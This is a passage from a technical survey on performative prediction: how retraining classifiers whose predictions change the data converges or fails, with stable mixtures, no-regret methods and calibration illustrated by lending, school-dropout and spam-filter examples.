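Averaging the predictions of two classifiers can produce a function outside their model class. For example, two logistic regressions on one feature, with slopes 0 and 4 and no intercept, have an average prediction of 0.5 at x = 0, 0.741 at x = 1 and 0.750 at x = 2. This average is not a logistic regression, because a logistic curve through the first two points would reach 0.891 at x = 2. Similarly, a ReLU network needs one hidden unit to represent max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but two to represent their average, |x|/2.

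Whether the class is convex can depend on what counts as the prediction. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a linear function, so its class is convex if the lender treats the log-odds as the prediction. The usual logarithmic loss is also convex in the log-odds, but its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so γ may be very small.

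### Two rules with nothing in between

A gap in the class, like a gap in Θ, can leave the class without a stable member. Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants will repay (y = 1) or default (y = −1). Two features, x₁ and x₂, originally always equal y, and the bank may use either one as its prediction. Applicants find out which feature the bank uses and manipulate it until it is no better than a coin toss, but leave the other alone. Under the loss ½(f − y)², whichever feature the bank deploys then has a loss of 1, while the other feature has a loss of 0, so neither rule is stable.

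Now let the bank use any average wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, and suppose that a share w of applicants scramble x₁ and, independently, a share 1 − w scramble x₂. The best fit to the resulting data puts a weight of

½ + (1 − 2w)/(2(1 − w + w²))

on x₁. This equals w only at w = ½, so the equal average is the one stable predictor. Its loss is 0.3125. If the bank cannot use averages, it could still choose between the two rules at random, as Farina and Perdomo propose for such cases.

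### Data that respond to predictions

Mofakhami and colleagues let the data depend on the deployed predictor f instead of its weights. This suits lending, where applicants react to scores and decisions and never see the weights. They measure how far apart two predictors are by

‖f − f'‖ = the root-mean-square difference between their predictions,

averaged over the base population, meaning the population before any deployment. To compare two populations, they use the chi-squared divergence,

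χ²(P', P) = the sum over all records z of (P'(z) − P(z))²/P(z).

If the default rate rises from 30% to 40%, the divergence is 0.01/0.3 + 0.01/0.7 ≈ 0.05. If it rises from 1% to 11%, the divergence is about 1, because the same change is large relative to the original 1%. If previously impossible records appear, the divergence is infinite. This rules out some earlier examples, such as applicants who all move exactly to a cut-off.

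Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction, and its gradient with respect to the prediction has length at most M.
- The square root of χ²(D(f'), D(f)) is at most L_χ‖f − f'‖. The constant L_χ plays the part that L played for Wasserstein distance.
- The mean squared difference between two predictors over the base population is at most C times what it is over any induced population. With C = 2, for instance, it is enough that no group shrinks to less than half its original share.

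If the class of predictors is also convex, then

‖f_G(θ) − f_G(θ')‖ ≤ (√C L_χ M/γ) ‖f_θ − f_θ'‖.

When the factor in brackets is below 1, exactly one stable predictor exists, and retraining converges to it geometrically, as in the contraction theorem for parameters.

The theorem allows the loss to be non-convex in the weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and predicts uv for everyone. If the outcome y is 1, the loss ½(uv − y)² is zero at the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but ½ at their midpoint (0, 0). The loss is therefore not convex in (u, v), although it is convex in the prediction and the network can predict any number.

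This example also shows why the theorem guarantees unique predictions but not unique weights. Suppose the mean outcome after deployment is 0.2 + 0.5uv. Every pair with uv = 0.4 is then stable, including (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Their midpoint (0.7, 0.7) predicts 0.49, which is not stable. The stable weights therefore form a curve that isn't convex, even though they all give the same prediction, 0.4. A lender checking whether two retrained networks agree should compare their predictions rather than their weights.

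### Why Wasserstein distance is not enough

The proof follows the same steps as the one for parameters, but bounds the effect of the response differently. Let a and b be the two retrained predictors. The proof has to bound how much the average of

(a(x) − b(x)) · ∇ℓ(b(x), y)

changes between the two populations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most M, times the root-mean-square difference between a and b, times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This uses only the size of the expression. A bound based on Wasserstein distance would also need a limit on how fast the expression changes from one record to a nearby one, and a network's predictions can change very steeply.

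Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which this steepness matters. In simplified notation, each predictor is f(x) = ux/a, where u is between 1 and 3 and a is tiny. After the bank deploys u, everyone's feature becomes x = au, so a candidate u' predicts u'u. Suppose the loss is lowest at a prediction of 3.75. Retraining then replaces u with 3.75/u, so if u starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. The class is convex and nobody's feature moves by more than 2a, but the predictors are steep enough to turn this tiny movement into a large change in predictions.

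The chi-squared condition can be much stricter than necessary, though. In the earlier example with a mean outcome of 0.2 + 0.5f, each retraining halved the distance to the stable value. But if the outcome is yes-or-no, predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is ½(f − y)², then L_χ is 1.25, because a given change in a default rate produces a larger divergence when the rate is near 20% than when it is near 50%. With M = γ = C = 1, the factor is also 1.25, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

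### Resample-if-rejected

Mofakhami and colleagues also describe a response, called resample-if-rejected, that meets their conditions. It represents people who try again after being rejected, such as social media users who reword a blocked post. In the credit version, the lender rejects an applicant whose features are x with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant replaces the features that people can manipulate with values drawn at random from the base population, and keeps the new values.

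Suppose δ = 0.7, all features can change, and half the population gets a prediction of 0 and half gets 0.3. The lender rejects 70% of the first group and all of the second, or 85% overall. Those rejected redraw their features, and half of them land in each group, so the first group grows to 57.5% of the population and the second shrinks to 42.5%.

No group can shrink to less than δ times its original share, which gives C = 1/δ. Mofakhami and colleagues also show that L_χ = 1/√δ. When only some features can change, their proof assumes that these are independent of the others. With squared loss, γ = 1 and M = 1 − δ, so the factor is

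(1 − δ)/δ,

which is below 1 when δ exceeds 0.5. The theorem therefore covers only cases in which the lender rejects everyone at least half the time. At δ = 0.9, the chance of rejection ranges from 90% to 100%, so the classifier has little influence on who has to redraw.

### What is lost when the class is not convex

The proof needs convexity when it uses the fact that b is the best predictor on its own data. If the class is convex, the lender could move b slightly towards a and stay within the class, so the loss cannot start to decrease in that direction. If the class has a gap there, the loss may well decrease as b starts to move towards a.

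For squared loss, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result without convexity. It requires that the class can match the true mean outcome for each x to within a root-mean-square error of ε, whichever of its members the lender has deployed. They compare retraining with f*, the predictor that would be stable if every function were available. Let q = 2√C L_χ M/γ, which is twice the earlier factor, and suppose that no group grows to more than 1/c times its original share. Then each round gives

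new distance to f* ≤ q × old distance + (3q/2 + 2C/(γc) + √(C/c)) ε.

If q is below 1, retraining ends up in a neighbourhood of f* whose size is proportional to ε. It may keep moving within this neighbourhood, and the class may have no stable member.

For resample-if-rejected, q is below 1 only if δ exceeds about 0.67. The long-run distance from f* is at most about 5ε at δ = 0.9 and 45ε at δ = 0.7. At δ = 0.7, all predictions lie between 0 and 0.3, so the bound is informative to the lender only if ε is below about 0.007.

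Mofakhami and colleagues tested this response on the Kaggle credit data, using a network with one hidden layer of six units and δ set to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. In each round, they trained the network until the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹ between steps. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, and also converged with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. Convergence was harder at smaller values of δ, where the theory gives no guarantee. The researchers suggest the stable network relies less on the features applicants can redraw, because those features carry less information about default after deployment.

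The plots give indirect evidence of stability, because they show performative risk and accuracy, which can level off while individual predictions still change. A network with six hidden units may also have an ε well above 0.007, so the particular problem probably explains the convergence at δ = 0.7 better than the theorem does.

### A better rate and an existence proof

Khorsandi and colleagues remove the constant C from the rate by measuring the distance between two predictors over the population that one of them induces, instead of over the base population. If the sensitivity condition holds with this distance, each round multiplies the distance to a stable predictor by at most L_χM/γ. A problem that meets the original conditions also meets the new one, with a constant at most √C times the original L_χ, so the new rate is never worse.

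They also state that this rate can't be improved in general, and a simple example confirms it. Suppose a forecaster makes the same prediction f, between −0.01 and 0.01, for everyone, and outcomes are 1 or −1 with mean kf, where k is below 1. With the loss ½(f − y)², M is 1.01 and L_χ is almost exactly k. The theorem guarantees a factor of about 1.01k, and the true factor is k.

For resample-if-rejected, the guarantee for a convex class still requires δ above 0.5. Khorsandi and colleagues claim a smaller constant, which would extend the guarantee to lower values of δ, but their proof omits a square near the end and the claim is false. As a counterexample, suppose a tiny group gets the highest prediction, 1 − δ, and everyone else gets 0. The group shrinks to about δ times its original share, and the new constant is about 1/δ, the same as √C L_χ.

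Under these assumptions, the new framework also shows that a stable predictor exists if the class is convex and compact, even when L_χM/γ is not below 1. The proof applies Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to sets of functions, to retraining, which is continuous here.

Compactness is a stronger requirement for functions than for lists of weights. The class of all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between 0 and 1 is convex but not compact. It includes functions that switch between 0 and 1 after every half, every quarter, every eighth and so on. Any two of these disagree on half the interval, so their root-mean-square difference is about 0.71 and no subsequence converges. If the features are bounded, linear scores with weights in a closed, bounded convex set form a class that is both convex and compact. Networks of a fixed size with bounded weights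 typically form a compact class that isn't convex. Adding all weighted averages of these networks, and the limits of those averages, makes the class convex and keeps it compact.

### Training on old data as well

The earlier algorithm that trains on a weighted combination of past datasets belongs to the family Khorsandi and colleagues call affine risk minimisers. It has the same stable classifiers as ordinary retraining because the weights add up to 1. If the lender deployed the same θ in every round that produced those datasets, the combined data follow D(θ), and refitting gives G(θ).

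Including old data also reduces the overshoot in the bank example with two features. Ordinary retraining ends up alternating between x₁ and x₂ unless it starts at their equal average, which is stable. If the bank trains on the last two datasets together, the weight on x₁ goes 1, 0, 0.5, 0.79, 0.32, 0.43, 0.66, 0.44 and settles at 0.5. With squared loss and an outcome of −kθ, averaging the last two datasets converges for every positive k below 2, whereas ordinary retraining converges only for k below 1.

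Khorsandi and colleagues claim a more general benefit, but the claim rests on an arithmetic error. According to their theorem, averaging two datasets guarantees convergence whenever L_χM/γ is below 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, instead of 1, provided that C is close to 1. The proof bounds the change in the training data by adding two terms, 1/4 and 1/2, and taking the square root of the sum to get √3/2. The first term should be (1/2)³ × 2² = 1/2, which makes the sum 1 and leaves the limit at 1.

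A counterexample shows that the claim itself is false. Divide the population into two equal groups with predictions f₁ and f₂, and allow every pair (f₁, f₂) in a disk of radius 0.01 around the origin. Outcomes are 1 or −1, and the two groups' mean outcomes are the deployed pair (f₁, f₂) rotated by 30° and multiplied by 1.1. This class is convex and compact, C is 1, and L_χM/γ is about 1.11. If a forecaster starts on the edge of the disk and retrains each round on the two most recent datasets, the predictions keep moving around the edge, eventually by 20° per round, and never converge.

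In the credit simulation described earlier, where older data did help, Khorsandi and colleagues set δ to 0.55, ran 50 rounds of retraining and averaged over 500 runs. All the methods ended at about the same performative risk. Longer histories reduced the oscillations but sometimes raised the risk during retraining. At this δ, the factor for a convex class is 0.82, but q is 1.64, so neither version of the theorem covers the network they used.

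In a second simulation, two ride-hailing firms set prices at 11 locations in Boston, with 25 samples of demand per round. Longer histories again mostly reduced the change in loss after each deployment, although old data made the results worse at first. A higher price lowers the firm's own demand, which lowers its next price, and averaging corrects this kind of overshooting. Some of the improvement may also come from reduced sampling noise, because combining datasets gives each fit more records.

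### How close do real networks come to a convex class?

According to D'Orazio and colleagues, a model's set of possible predictions is convex in two extreme cases: linear models and networks large enough to fit any dataset. Such a network can produce any list of predictions for the n records in its training data, and the set of all such lists is convex. But a lender wants the probability of default for new applicants, whose features may have changed, and a network that predicts exactly 0 or 1 for each past borrower has overfit the yes-or-no outcomes. Limiting the network's size or weights helps prevent this overfitting, but may also make its set of possible predictions non-convex.

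Mofakhami and colleagues rely instead on the fact that large networks can approximate any sufficiently regular function. A large network can therefore make ε small if the mean outcome changes at a bounded rate with x under every distribution that the class can induce. But this argument doesn't give a practical network size, and the numbers for resample-if-rejected show how small ε may have to be.

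Ensembles give a convex set more directly. If a lender trains a fixed list of networks and then adjusts only the weights in their average, the result is a linear model whose features are the networks' predictions. The class of predictors and the set of weights are both convex, and squared loss is convex in the weights. A stable ensemble therefore exists if the data are bounded and change continuously with the weights. But it is stable only relative to that list, because a network outside the list might fit the induced data better.

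If the lender retrains the networks too, the set of ensembles of a limited size is still nearly convex. Suppose all predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the lender wants to imitate a weighted average of any number of networks. If it draws N of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averages their predictions, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4N). Some choice of N networks must have an error no larger than this, so 100 networks are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

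None of this guarantees that training finds the best network, but the theorems of Mofakhami and Khorsandi and their colleagues assume that each round of retraining finds the lowest possible loss in the class. D'Orazio and colleagues note that finding the global minimum of a smooth non-convex function can be intractable, but they take the ability of large networks to fit even random labels as strong evidence that training usually gets close enough in practice. If training stops at a local minimum instead, the network may stay the same from round to round even though a better one exists for the same data.

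### Settling for a slope of zero

*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) therefore aims for a weaker property. It calls θ stationary performatively stable if the average slope S(θ) is zero, which is the earlier first-order condition when there are no constraints. With a non-convex loss, such a θ could be a local minimum, a saddle point or a maximum of the loss on the data that θ induces.

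Their method deploys θ, draws a record, takes one small gradient step and repeats. Each step lowers the loss on the current data, but the next deployment can raise it again by changing the data. Suppose the loss changes by at most B per unit of movement in the record, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient estimates. In the simplest case, where σ does not depend on the slope, the squared length of S, averaged over T steps, is at most

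(a constant)/√T + 4BL(σ + BL).

The second term doesn't vanish however long the lender trains. If BL = 0.1 and σ = 1, it is 0.44. Averaging 100 records for each step cuts σ to 0.1 and the term to 0.08.

The theorem needs no condition like ρ < 1, but its guarantee can be weak. Suppose every record z equals θ + 1, and a candidate θ' has the loss √(1 + (θ' − z)²). The slope at the deployed classifier is always −1/√2, so no classifier is stationary and gradient steps raise θ forever. The theorem still holds because its bound allows a squared slope of up to 4, and the actual value is 0.5.

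Li and Wai also analyse taking many gradient steps between deployments. This removes the part of the error floor that comes from noise and leaves a term proportional to (BL)². In their main experiment, they trained a spam filter with 3,421 parameters on 4,601 emails, while simulated spammers adjusted their messages to lower the filter's score. The filter came close to a slope of zero, and making the spammers respond ten times as strongly had little visible effect. Li and Wai suspect this is due to how they modelled the spammers. With a much stronger response, taking several steps between deployments did relatively better.

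*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise in another way. Its algorithm occasionally computes the average gradient over the whole population and uses it to correct the individual steps that follow. The part of the error that shrinks with training then falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T, and the part that remains depends on the sensitivity but not on the noise. In tests on credit records and on image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the method reached small gradients faster and more steadily than Li and Wai's. However, computing the full gradients requires data on everyone in the population.

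A lender that reaches a slope near zero can look for a better network by training several more on the current data from different starting points. If one has a lower loss than the deployed network, the difference is a lower bound on the stability gap. If none does, the deployed network may be stable, but the search cannot prove it.

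## What structure remains if classifiers are chosen at random?

A lender that averages the weights of two classifiers gets a third classifier, and people may respond to it quite differently than to either original. The lender can instead keep both and draw one at random for each prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo) calls a random choice among classifiers a stable mixture if no single classifier would do better on the data that choice induces. Stable mixtures always form a convex set, and nearly stable ones exist even when no single classifier is close to stable.

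### Drawing one classifier instead of averaging two

Suppose a mixture μ deploys the classifiers θ₁, …, θ_k with probabilities w₁, …, w_k. If the draw picks θᵢ, the records come from D(θᵢ). The mixture is ε-stable if, for every θ' in Θ,

Σ wᵢ DPR(θᵢ, θᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ DPR(θᵢ, θ') + ε.

On the left, each classifier is evaluated only on the data it induced, while on the right, a single alternative θ' is evaluated on all the data. If one classifier has probability 1, the condition reduces to the earlier definition of a stable classifier.

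Consider again the school that helps students with a predicted dropout risk of at least 1/2, where no single prediction has a stability gap below 1/4. Now let the school toss a coin for each student between predictions of 1/2 − a and 1/2. Students with the lower prediction drop out, at a squared loss of (1/2 + a)², and the others stay, at a loss of 1/4. Half the students drop out overall, so the best fixed prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The gap is therefore

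½[(1/2 + a)² + 1/4] − 1/4 = (a + a²)/2,

which is about 0.005 for a = 0.01. Averaging the two predictions would give 0.495. Everyone would then drop out, and the gap would be 0.255.

### Why stable mixtures form a convex set

For a fixed rival θ', write

Φ(μ, θ') = Σ wᵢ [DPR(θᵢ, θᵢ) − DPR(θᵢ, θ')]

for the loss that switching from the mixture to θ' would save. The brackets do not depend on the weights, so Φ is linear in the weights. For each rival, the mixtures with Φ(μ, θ') ≤ 0 therefore form a half-space. The stable mixtures lie in all of these half-spaces at once, so they form a convex set. This holds for any loss, any menu and any distribution map, although the set may be empty.

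A stable classifier is a stable mixture with all its weight on one classifier, so any random choice among stable classifiers is also stable. For example, suppose the company behind the payment app launches it in many towns, and the shops in each town see only that town's forecast. The company publishes a forecast of 0 in three-quarters of the towns and 1 in the rest. Both forecasts come true, so the mixture has no loss. The average forecast, 1/4, is not stable.

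The best single forecast for all these towns is 1/4, with a loss of 0.1875, so the mixture's stability gap is −0.1875. The gap can be negative because a mixture uses different classifiers on different data, while each rival is a single classifier used on all of the data. A single classifier's gap is never negative, because the classifier is one of its own rivals. A mixture is therefore called stable if its gap is zero or less.

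Randomising thus guarantees versions of all three properties that can fail for classifiers. The data distribution induced by a mixture is linear in the mixture's weights, because it is a weighted average of the distributions D(θᵢ). The set of all mixtures is convex, and so is the set of stable mixtures. However, D may still be nonlinear in θ, and the set of stable classifiers may still be non-convex.

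### Why nearly stable mixtures exist

Farina and Perdomo's September 2026 work on minimal deployments proves that nearly stable mixtures exist whenever Θ is convex and compact and the loss is convex and continuous in θ. The proof uses a game between a designer, who picks the mixture μ to make Φ(μ, θ') small, and a critic, who picks the rival θ' to make it large.

1. Suppose the critic moves first and names θ'. The designer can then deploy θ' itself with certainty, which makes Φ zero.
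2. Φ is linear in the weights. It is also concave and continuous in θ', because the rival's convex loss enters with a minus sign.
3. For a function like this, Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 shows that the order of moves does not affect the value of the game.
4. By step 1, that value is at most zero. So even if the designer moves first, for any α > 0 there is a mixture of finitely many classifiers with Φ(μ, θ') < α for every rival.

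The distribution map D enters only through the numbers DPR(θᵢ, θ'), so it can have arbitrary discontinuities. This is the main advantage over the existence theorem for stable classifiers, which requires D to be continuous.

The gap may approach zero without reaching it, as in the school example. A fixed prediction of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whatever the students do. If a mixture ever predicts below 1/2, the students who receive those predictions drop out at a loss above 1/4 and the others stay at a loss of at least 1/4, so the fixed prediction does better. If it never predicts below 1/2, everyone stays, and a fixed prediction of 0 would have zero loss. Shrinking a to zero doesn't help, because both predictions then become 1/2.

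A non-convex loss can keep the gap well above zero. In the earlier example, the loss is 1 − (z − θ')² and every record equals the deployed θ, so every classifier has a loss of 1 on its own data. Switching to 0 would lower the loss by θ², and switching to 1 would lower it by (1 − θ)². The average of these two reductions is at least 1/4 for every θ, so for any mixture, at least one of the two switches lowers the expected loss by 1/4 or more.

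Choosing at random does not make up for classifiers missing from the allowed set either. Suppose the bank that may use only feature x₁ or only feature x₂ tosses a coin to choose between them. If applicants find out which feature the coin picked, they scramble that one, and the bank's loss is always 1. Always using x₁ would have a loss of 1 on half of these data and 0 on the other half, so its average loss would be 1/2 lower. The coin toss is stable only if applicants must act before the draw. Half of them might then scramble x₁ and half x₂, which gives both rules a loss of 1/2. But then people respond to the mixture, whereas Farina and Perdomo's definition has them respond to the classifier that the bank drew.

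### Finding a stable mixture by no-regret learning

In each round t, an online algorithm chooses a classifier θ_t, then learns the loss function for that round and updates. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary chooses each loss function after seeing θ_t. This guarantee therefore also holds when the loss functions come from a population that reacts to θ_t.

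Farina and Perdomo use this to find stable mixtures. In each round, the lender deploys θ_t, draws a record z_t from D(θ_t), and passes the loss ℓ(z_t; θ) to the algorithm. After T rounds, the lender mixes all the deployed classifiers with equal weights. On the observed records, switching to any fixed rival would have reduced the total loss by at most the regret, or regret/T per round. The expected reduction differs from the observed one only by sampling noise, which averages zero in every round because z_t is drawn after the algorithm chooses θ_t. So, on average over the samples, no fixed rival beats the mixture by more than regret/T.

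Known regret bounds then give the rates below, where M bounds the length of the loss gradient and R is the diameter of Θ.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient steps of size R/(M√t) | 1.5MR/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient steps of size 1/(γt), or retraining on all past data | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared or logistic loss without a penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Proportional to d log T/T |

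The last row matters because these two common losses are not strongly convex on every record, so the contraction theorem for retraining does not cover them. The bounds describe an average over many possible runs. For the mixture from a single run, Farina and Perdomo's high-probability bound adds a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√T. They leave open whether a faster rate is possible in the single-run case.

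In the school example, retraining on all past data means predicting the average outcome so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, alternating between 1/2 and values just below it. After 1,000 rounds, the equal mixture has a gap of 0.003, within the bound of 0.008.

Training on the whole history matters here. If the school retrains only on the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1, as before. The equal mixture of these predictions has a loss of 1, compared with 1/4 for a fixed prediction of 1/2, so its gap is 3/4. Farina and Perdomo's result therefore does not show that ordinary retraining produces stable mixtures.

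The method extends to several lenders whose classifiers affect each other's data. If each uses a no-regret algorithm, no lender could have done much better on average by keeping one classifier throughout. An earlier theorem by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues required the sum of the lenders' squared ρ values to be below 1, which fails for four lenders with ρ = 0.5 each. The new result has no such condition, but the lenders must all use their classifiers from the same randomly drawn round. If each lender draws its own round separately, the guarantee may fail.

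A similar guarantee holds when the data in each round may depend on every earlier deployment. The result is then a stable sequence, which means that no fixed classifier would have done much better, averaged over the rounds, on the data that actually appeared. The guarantee covers only that data. If the lender later deploys the same classifiers in a different order, it may see different data.

### Getting there with fewer deployments

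No-regret learning can take many rounds, each requiring a new deployment. As Farina and Perdomo point out, a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their September 2026 method therefore learns more from each deployment.

It uses the average slope S(θ) of the loss at a deployed classifier. The first-order gap of a mixture is the largest value of

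Σ wᵢ S(θᵢ) · (θᵢ − θ')

over all rivals θ'. For a convex loss, the stability gap is at most this large. Finding a mixture with a small first-order gap is called an expected variational inequality, because the condition has to hold only on average over the draw. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, showed that this problem can be solved in polynomial time even if S is not monotone. Farina and Perdomo adapt the approach to slopes estimated from samples, and reduce the number of deployments.

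1. The algorithm keeps a region of possible rivals, which at first contains all of Θ. It picks a point θ well inside the region. If θ is in Θ, the lender deploys it and estimates S(θ) from a batch of records.
2. Any rival θ' with S(θ) · (θ' − θ) > 0 lies uphill from θ, so switching to it would not reduce the loss on those data. The algorithm discards all such rivals, which cuts the region along a plane through θ.
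3. It repeats this until the region is very small. If some rival still beat every deployed classifier by more than ε to first order, a ball of nearby rivals would have survived every cut. Once the region is too small to hold that ball, there is no such rival.
4. For each rival, there is now at least one deployed classifier that it does not beat by more than ε. The minimax theorem turns this into a single set of weights that works against all rivals. The lender can compute the weights from its existing records.

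In the school example, the method becomes a binary search. A prediction of 1/2 leads to an outcome of 0, so the algorithm discards everything above 1/2. A prediction of 1/4 leads to an outcome of 1, so it discards everything below 1/4. The next predictions are 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and the seventh is about 0.492. Choosing at random between that prediction and 1/2, with almost equal probability, gives a gap of about 0.004. Retraining on all past data takes about 770 deployments to reach the same gap.

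With d parameters, the method needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, up to logarithmic factors. Each deployment needs about 1/ε² records for a convex loss, or 1/ε for a strongly convex one. The final mixture can be reduced to d + 2 classifiers. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem on convex combinations, because the first-order gap depends on the weights only through d + 1 averages (the d entries of the average slope and the average of S(θᵢ) · θᵢ).

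Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They choose a distribution map for which deploying θ reveals only the value and slope of some convex function f at θ. They show that the value of f at the mean of any ε-stable mixture is within ε of the minimum of f. Known lower bounds on the number of queries needed to minimise a convex function therefore apply to the number of deployments. If ε is below a constant divided by d, any algorithm needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) deployments, or 1/ε² if that is smaller.

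The new method is therefore best when high accuracy is needed and the model has a moderate number of parameters. With a million parameters, it could take millions of deployments. If MR = 1, the gradient steps in the table reach an average gap of 0.1 after 225 rounds, regardless of the number of parameters.

### When the mean can replace the mixture

A lender may prefer a single classifier to one drawn at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that, under the assumptions of the contraction theorem with ρ at most 1, the mean of any mixture with a first-order gap of at most ε is an ε-stable classifier.

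Let m be the mean of the mixture, and let r = G(m) be the best classifier on the data that m induces. As before, H(a, b) is the average slope of the loss at b on the data that a induces, so S(θ) = H(θ, θ).

1. For each θ in the mixture, strong convexity gives DPR(m, θ) − DPR(m, r) ≤ H(m, θ) · (θ − r) − (γ/2)‖θ − r‖².
2. Replacing H(m, θ) by S(θ) changes the first term on the right by at most Lβ‖θ − m‖‖θ − r‖, which is at most (Lβ/2)(‖θ − m‖² + ‖θ − r‖²).
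3. Averaged over the mixture, S(θ) · (θ − r) is at most ε, because r is one of the rivals in the first-order gap.
4. Strong convexity also makes the average of DPR(m, θ) at least DPR(m, m) plus γ/2 times the average of ‖θ − m‖².

Together these give

DPR(m, m) − DPR(m, r) ≤ ε + ½(Lβ − γ) × average of (‖θ − r‖² + ‖θ − m‖²).

The left side is the stability gap of the mean. If ρ is at most 1, Lβ − γ is not positive, so the gap is at most ε.

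A small stability gap for the mixture would not be enough, because a mixture can be exactly stable without being concentrated on a stable classifier, even when there is only one. In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss of θ' on a record z is ½(θ' − z)², and deploying θ makes every record equal 2θ/3. Then ρ is 2/3, and 0 is the only stable classifier. A mixture that deploys 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4 has a loss of 1/24. The best fixed classifier on its data, 1/2, also has a loss of 1/24, so the mixture is exactly stable. But its mean, 3/4, induces records of 1/2 and has a stability gap of 1/32. The mixture fails the first-order condition, because its first-order gap is 1/4.

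At ρ = 1, this gives the first method with a guarantee for finding a stable classifier from samples. The ellipsoid method described earlier assumed that the lender could retrain exactly. Unlike in ordinary retraining, the number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1 from below. However, the mean can still be some way from the stable classifier even when the gap is small. The bound on the squared distance is 2ε/((γ − Lβ)(1 − ρ)²), so with γ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the distance could be as large as 0.045.

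*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) proves that some point satisfies Minty's condition exactly when no mixture has a negative first-order gap. In the payment app example, an equal mixture of the forecasts 1/4 and 3/4 has a first-order gap of −0.047, so no forecast satisfies the condition. A lender that finds a mixture with a negative gap in its own records can conclude that S is not both monotone and continuous.

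### Stability through calibration

Perdomo obtains randomised stability in a different way, for predictions that affect people's outcomes but not their features. Each person's outcome y may depend on their features x and their own prediction p in any way, even discontinuously. A predictor is ε-multicalibrated for a collection of tests c if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is within ε of zero for every test. The test c = 1 checks that predictions are right on average. A test that equals 1 for people under 30 and 0 for everyone else checks the average error in that age group.

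The link to stability is a short calculation. For any rival prediction h(x),

½(p − y)² − ½(h − y)² = (p − h)(p − y) − ½(p − h)².

The left side is the loss the rival would save. On the right, the last term can only lower the total, and p − h is the difference between p − ½ and h − ½. If the predictor passes the test p − ½, and the test h(x) − ½ for each rival h, the average saving is at most 2ε, so the predictor is 2ε-stable. Perdomo states the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, but this identity holds for any numerical outcome.

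To find such a predictor, Perdomo uses an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For each new person, it adds up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to errors from similar people and similar predictions. It then searches for a prediction that makes this sum zero, or predicts 0 or 1 if none does. This keeps the accumulated errors small whatever the outcome. The final predictor picks a past round at random and uses the rule from that round.

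Perdomo's set of rivals does not have to be convex, because the predictor need not belong to it. This avoids the earlier difficulty with neural networks, provided that features do not respond to the predictor. The guarantee requires a lot of data. With 100 tests and a million people, it gives ε ≈ 0.021 with 95% confidence, and so a stability gap of at most 0.042.

### Objections to randomising

In the school example with a = 0.01, both deployed predictions are badly wrong about their own data. All the students with a predicted risk of 0.50 stay, and all those with 0.49 drop out, so the stability gaps are 0.25 and 0.26. The mixture appears stable only because the definition pools the two groups and compares the mixture only with rivals that make a single prediction for both. A school that sorted its records by prediction would see the problem and want to retrain on either group.

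Farina and Perdomo defend mixtures with the example of Wisconsin's dropout predictions. Each student responds to the prediction made about them, not to the mixture, and no single model would have done better than the mixture on average over all students, so the education department has no reason to retrain. This argument works for a department that pools its records and looks for one replacement model, but not for one that tracks which model made each prediction.

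In game theory, stable classifiers correspond to Nash equilibria and stable mixtures to coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws moves for all the players together, and no player can gain by ignoring the mediator and always making the same move. A player who has seen their instruction may still want to disobey it, just as a school that knows it drew 0.49 would rather predict 1 for those students. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* makes the comparison precise for a slightly looser version of coarse correlated equilibrium, which limits the players' average gain. Because stable mixtures meet a weaker requirement than stable classifiers, algorithms can find them efficiently even where finding a stable classifier is PPAD-hard.

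People may also object to random treatment when two students with identical records get different predictions and only one of them gets help. The school lottery described earlier also treats identical students differently, but there a prediction of 0.5 is each student's correct risk before the draw. Under the mixture, the draw comes before the prediction, so the outcome is already certain even though the prediction is 0.49 or 0.50. When ρ is at most 1, a lender can avoid random treatment by deploying the mean of a mixture with a small first-order gap. In the school example, the mean can't replace the mixture because the response jumps.

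## Is a stable classifier a good one?

A stable classifier fits its own data as well as possible, but another classifier might have produced data that are easier to fit. In the coin example with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this costs very little, since the stable forecast has a performative risk of 0.2006 and the optimal one 0.2000. The general formula for the difference is

PR(θ_S) − PR(θ_O) = m²s²/((1 − s)²(1 − 2s)),

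which rises to 0.0089 at s = 0.25, about 14 times as much. A weak response therefore makes stability a good substitute for optimality here. A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues extends this to other problems, though its guarantee can be too weak to be useful.

### A bound on the distance

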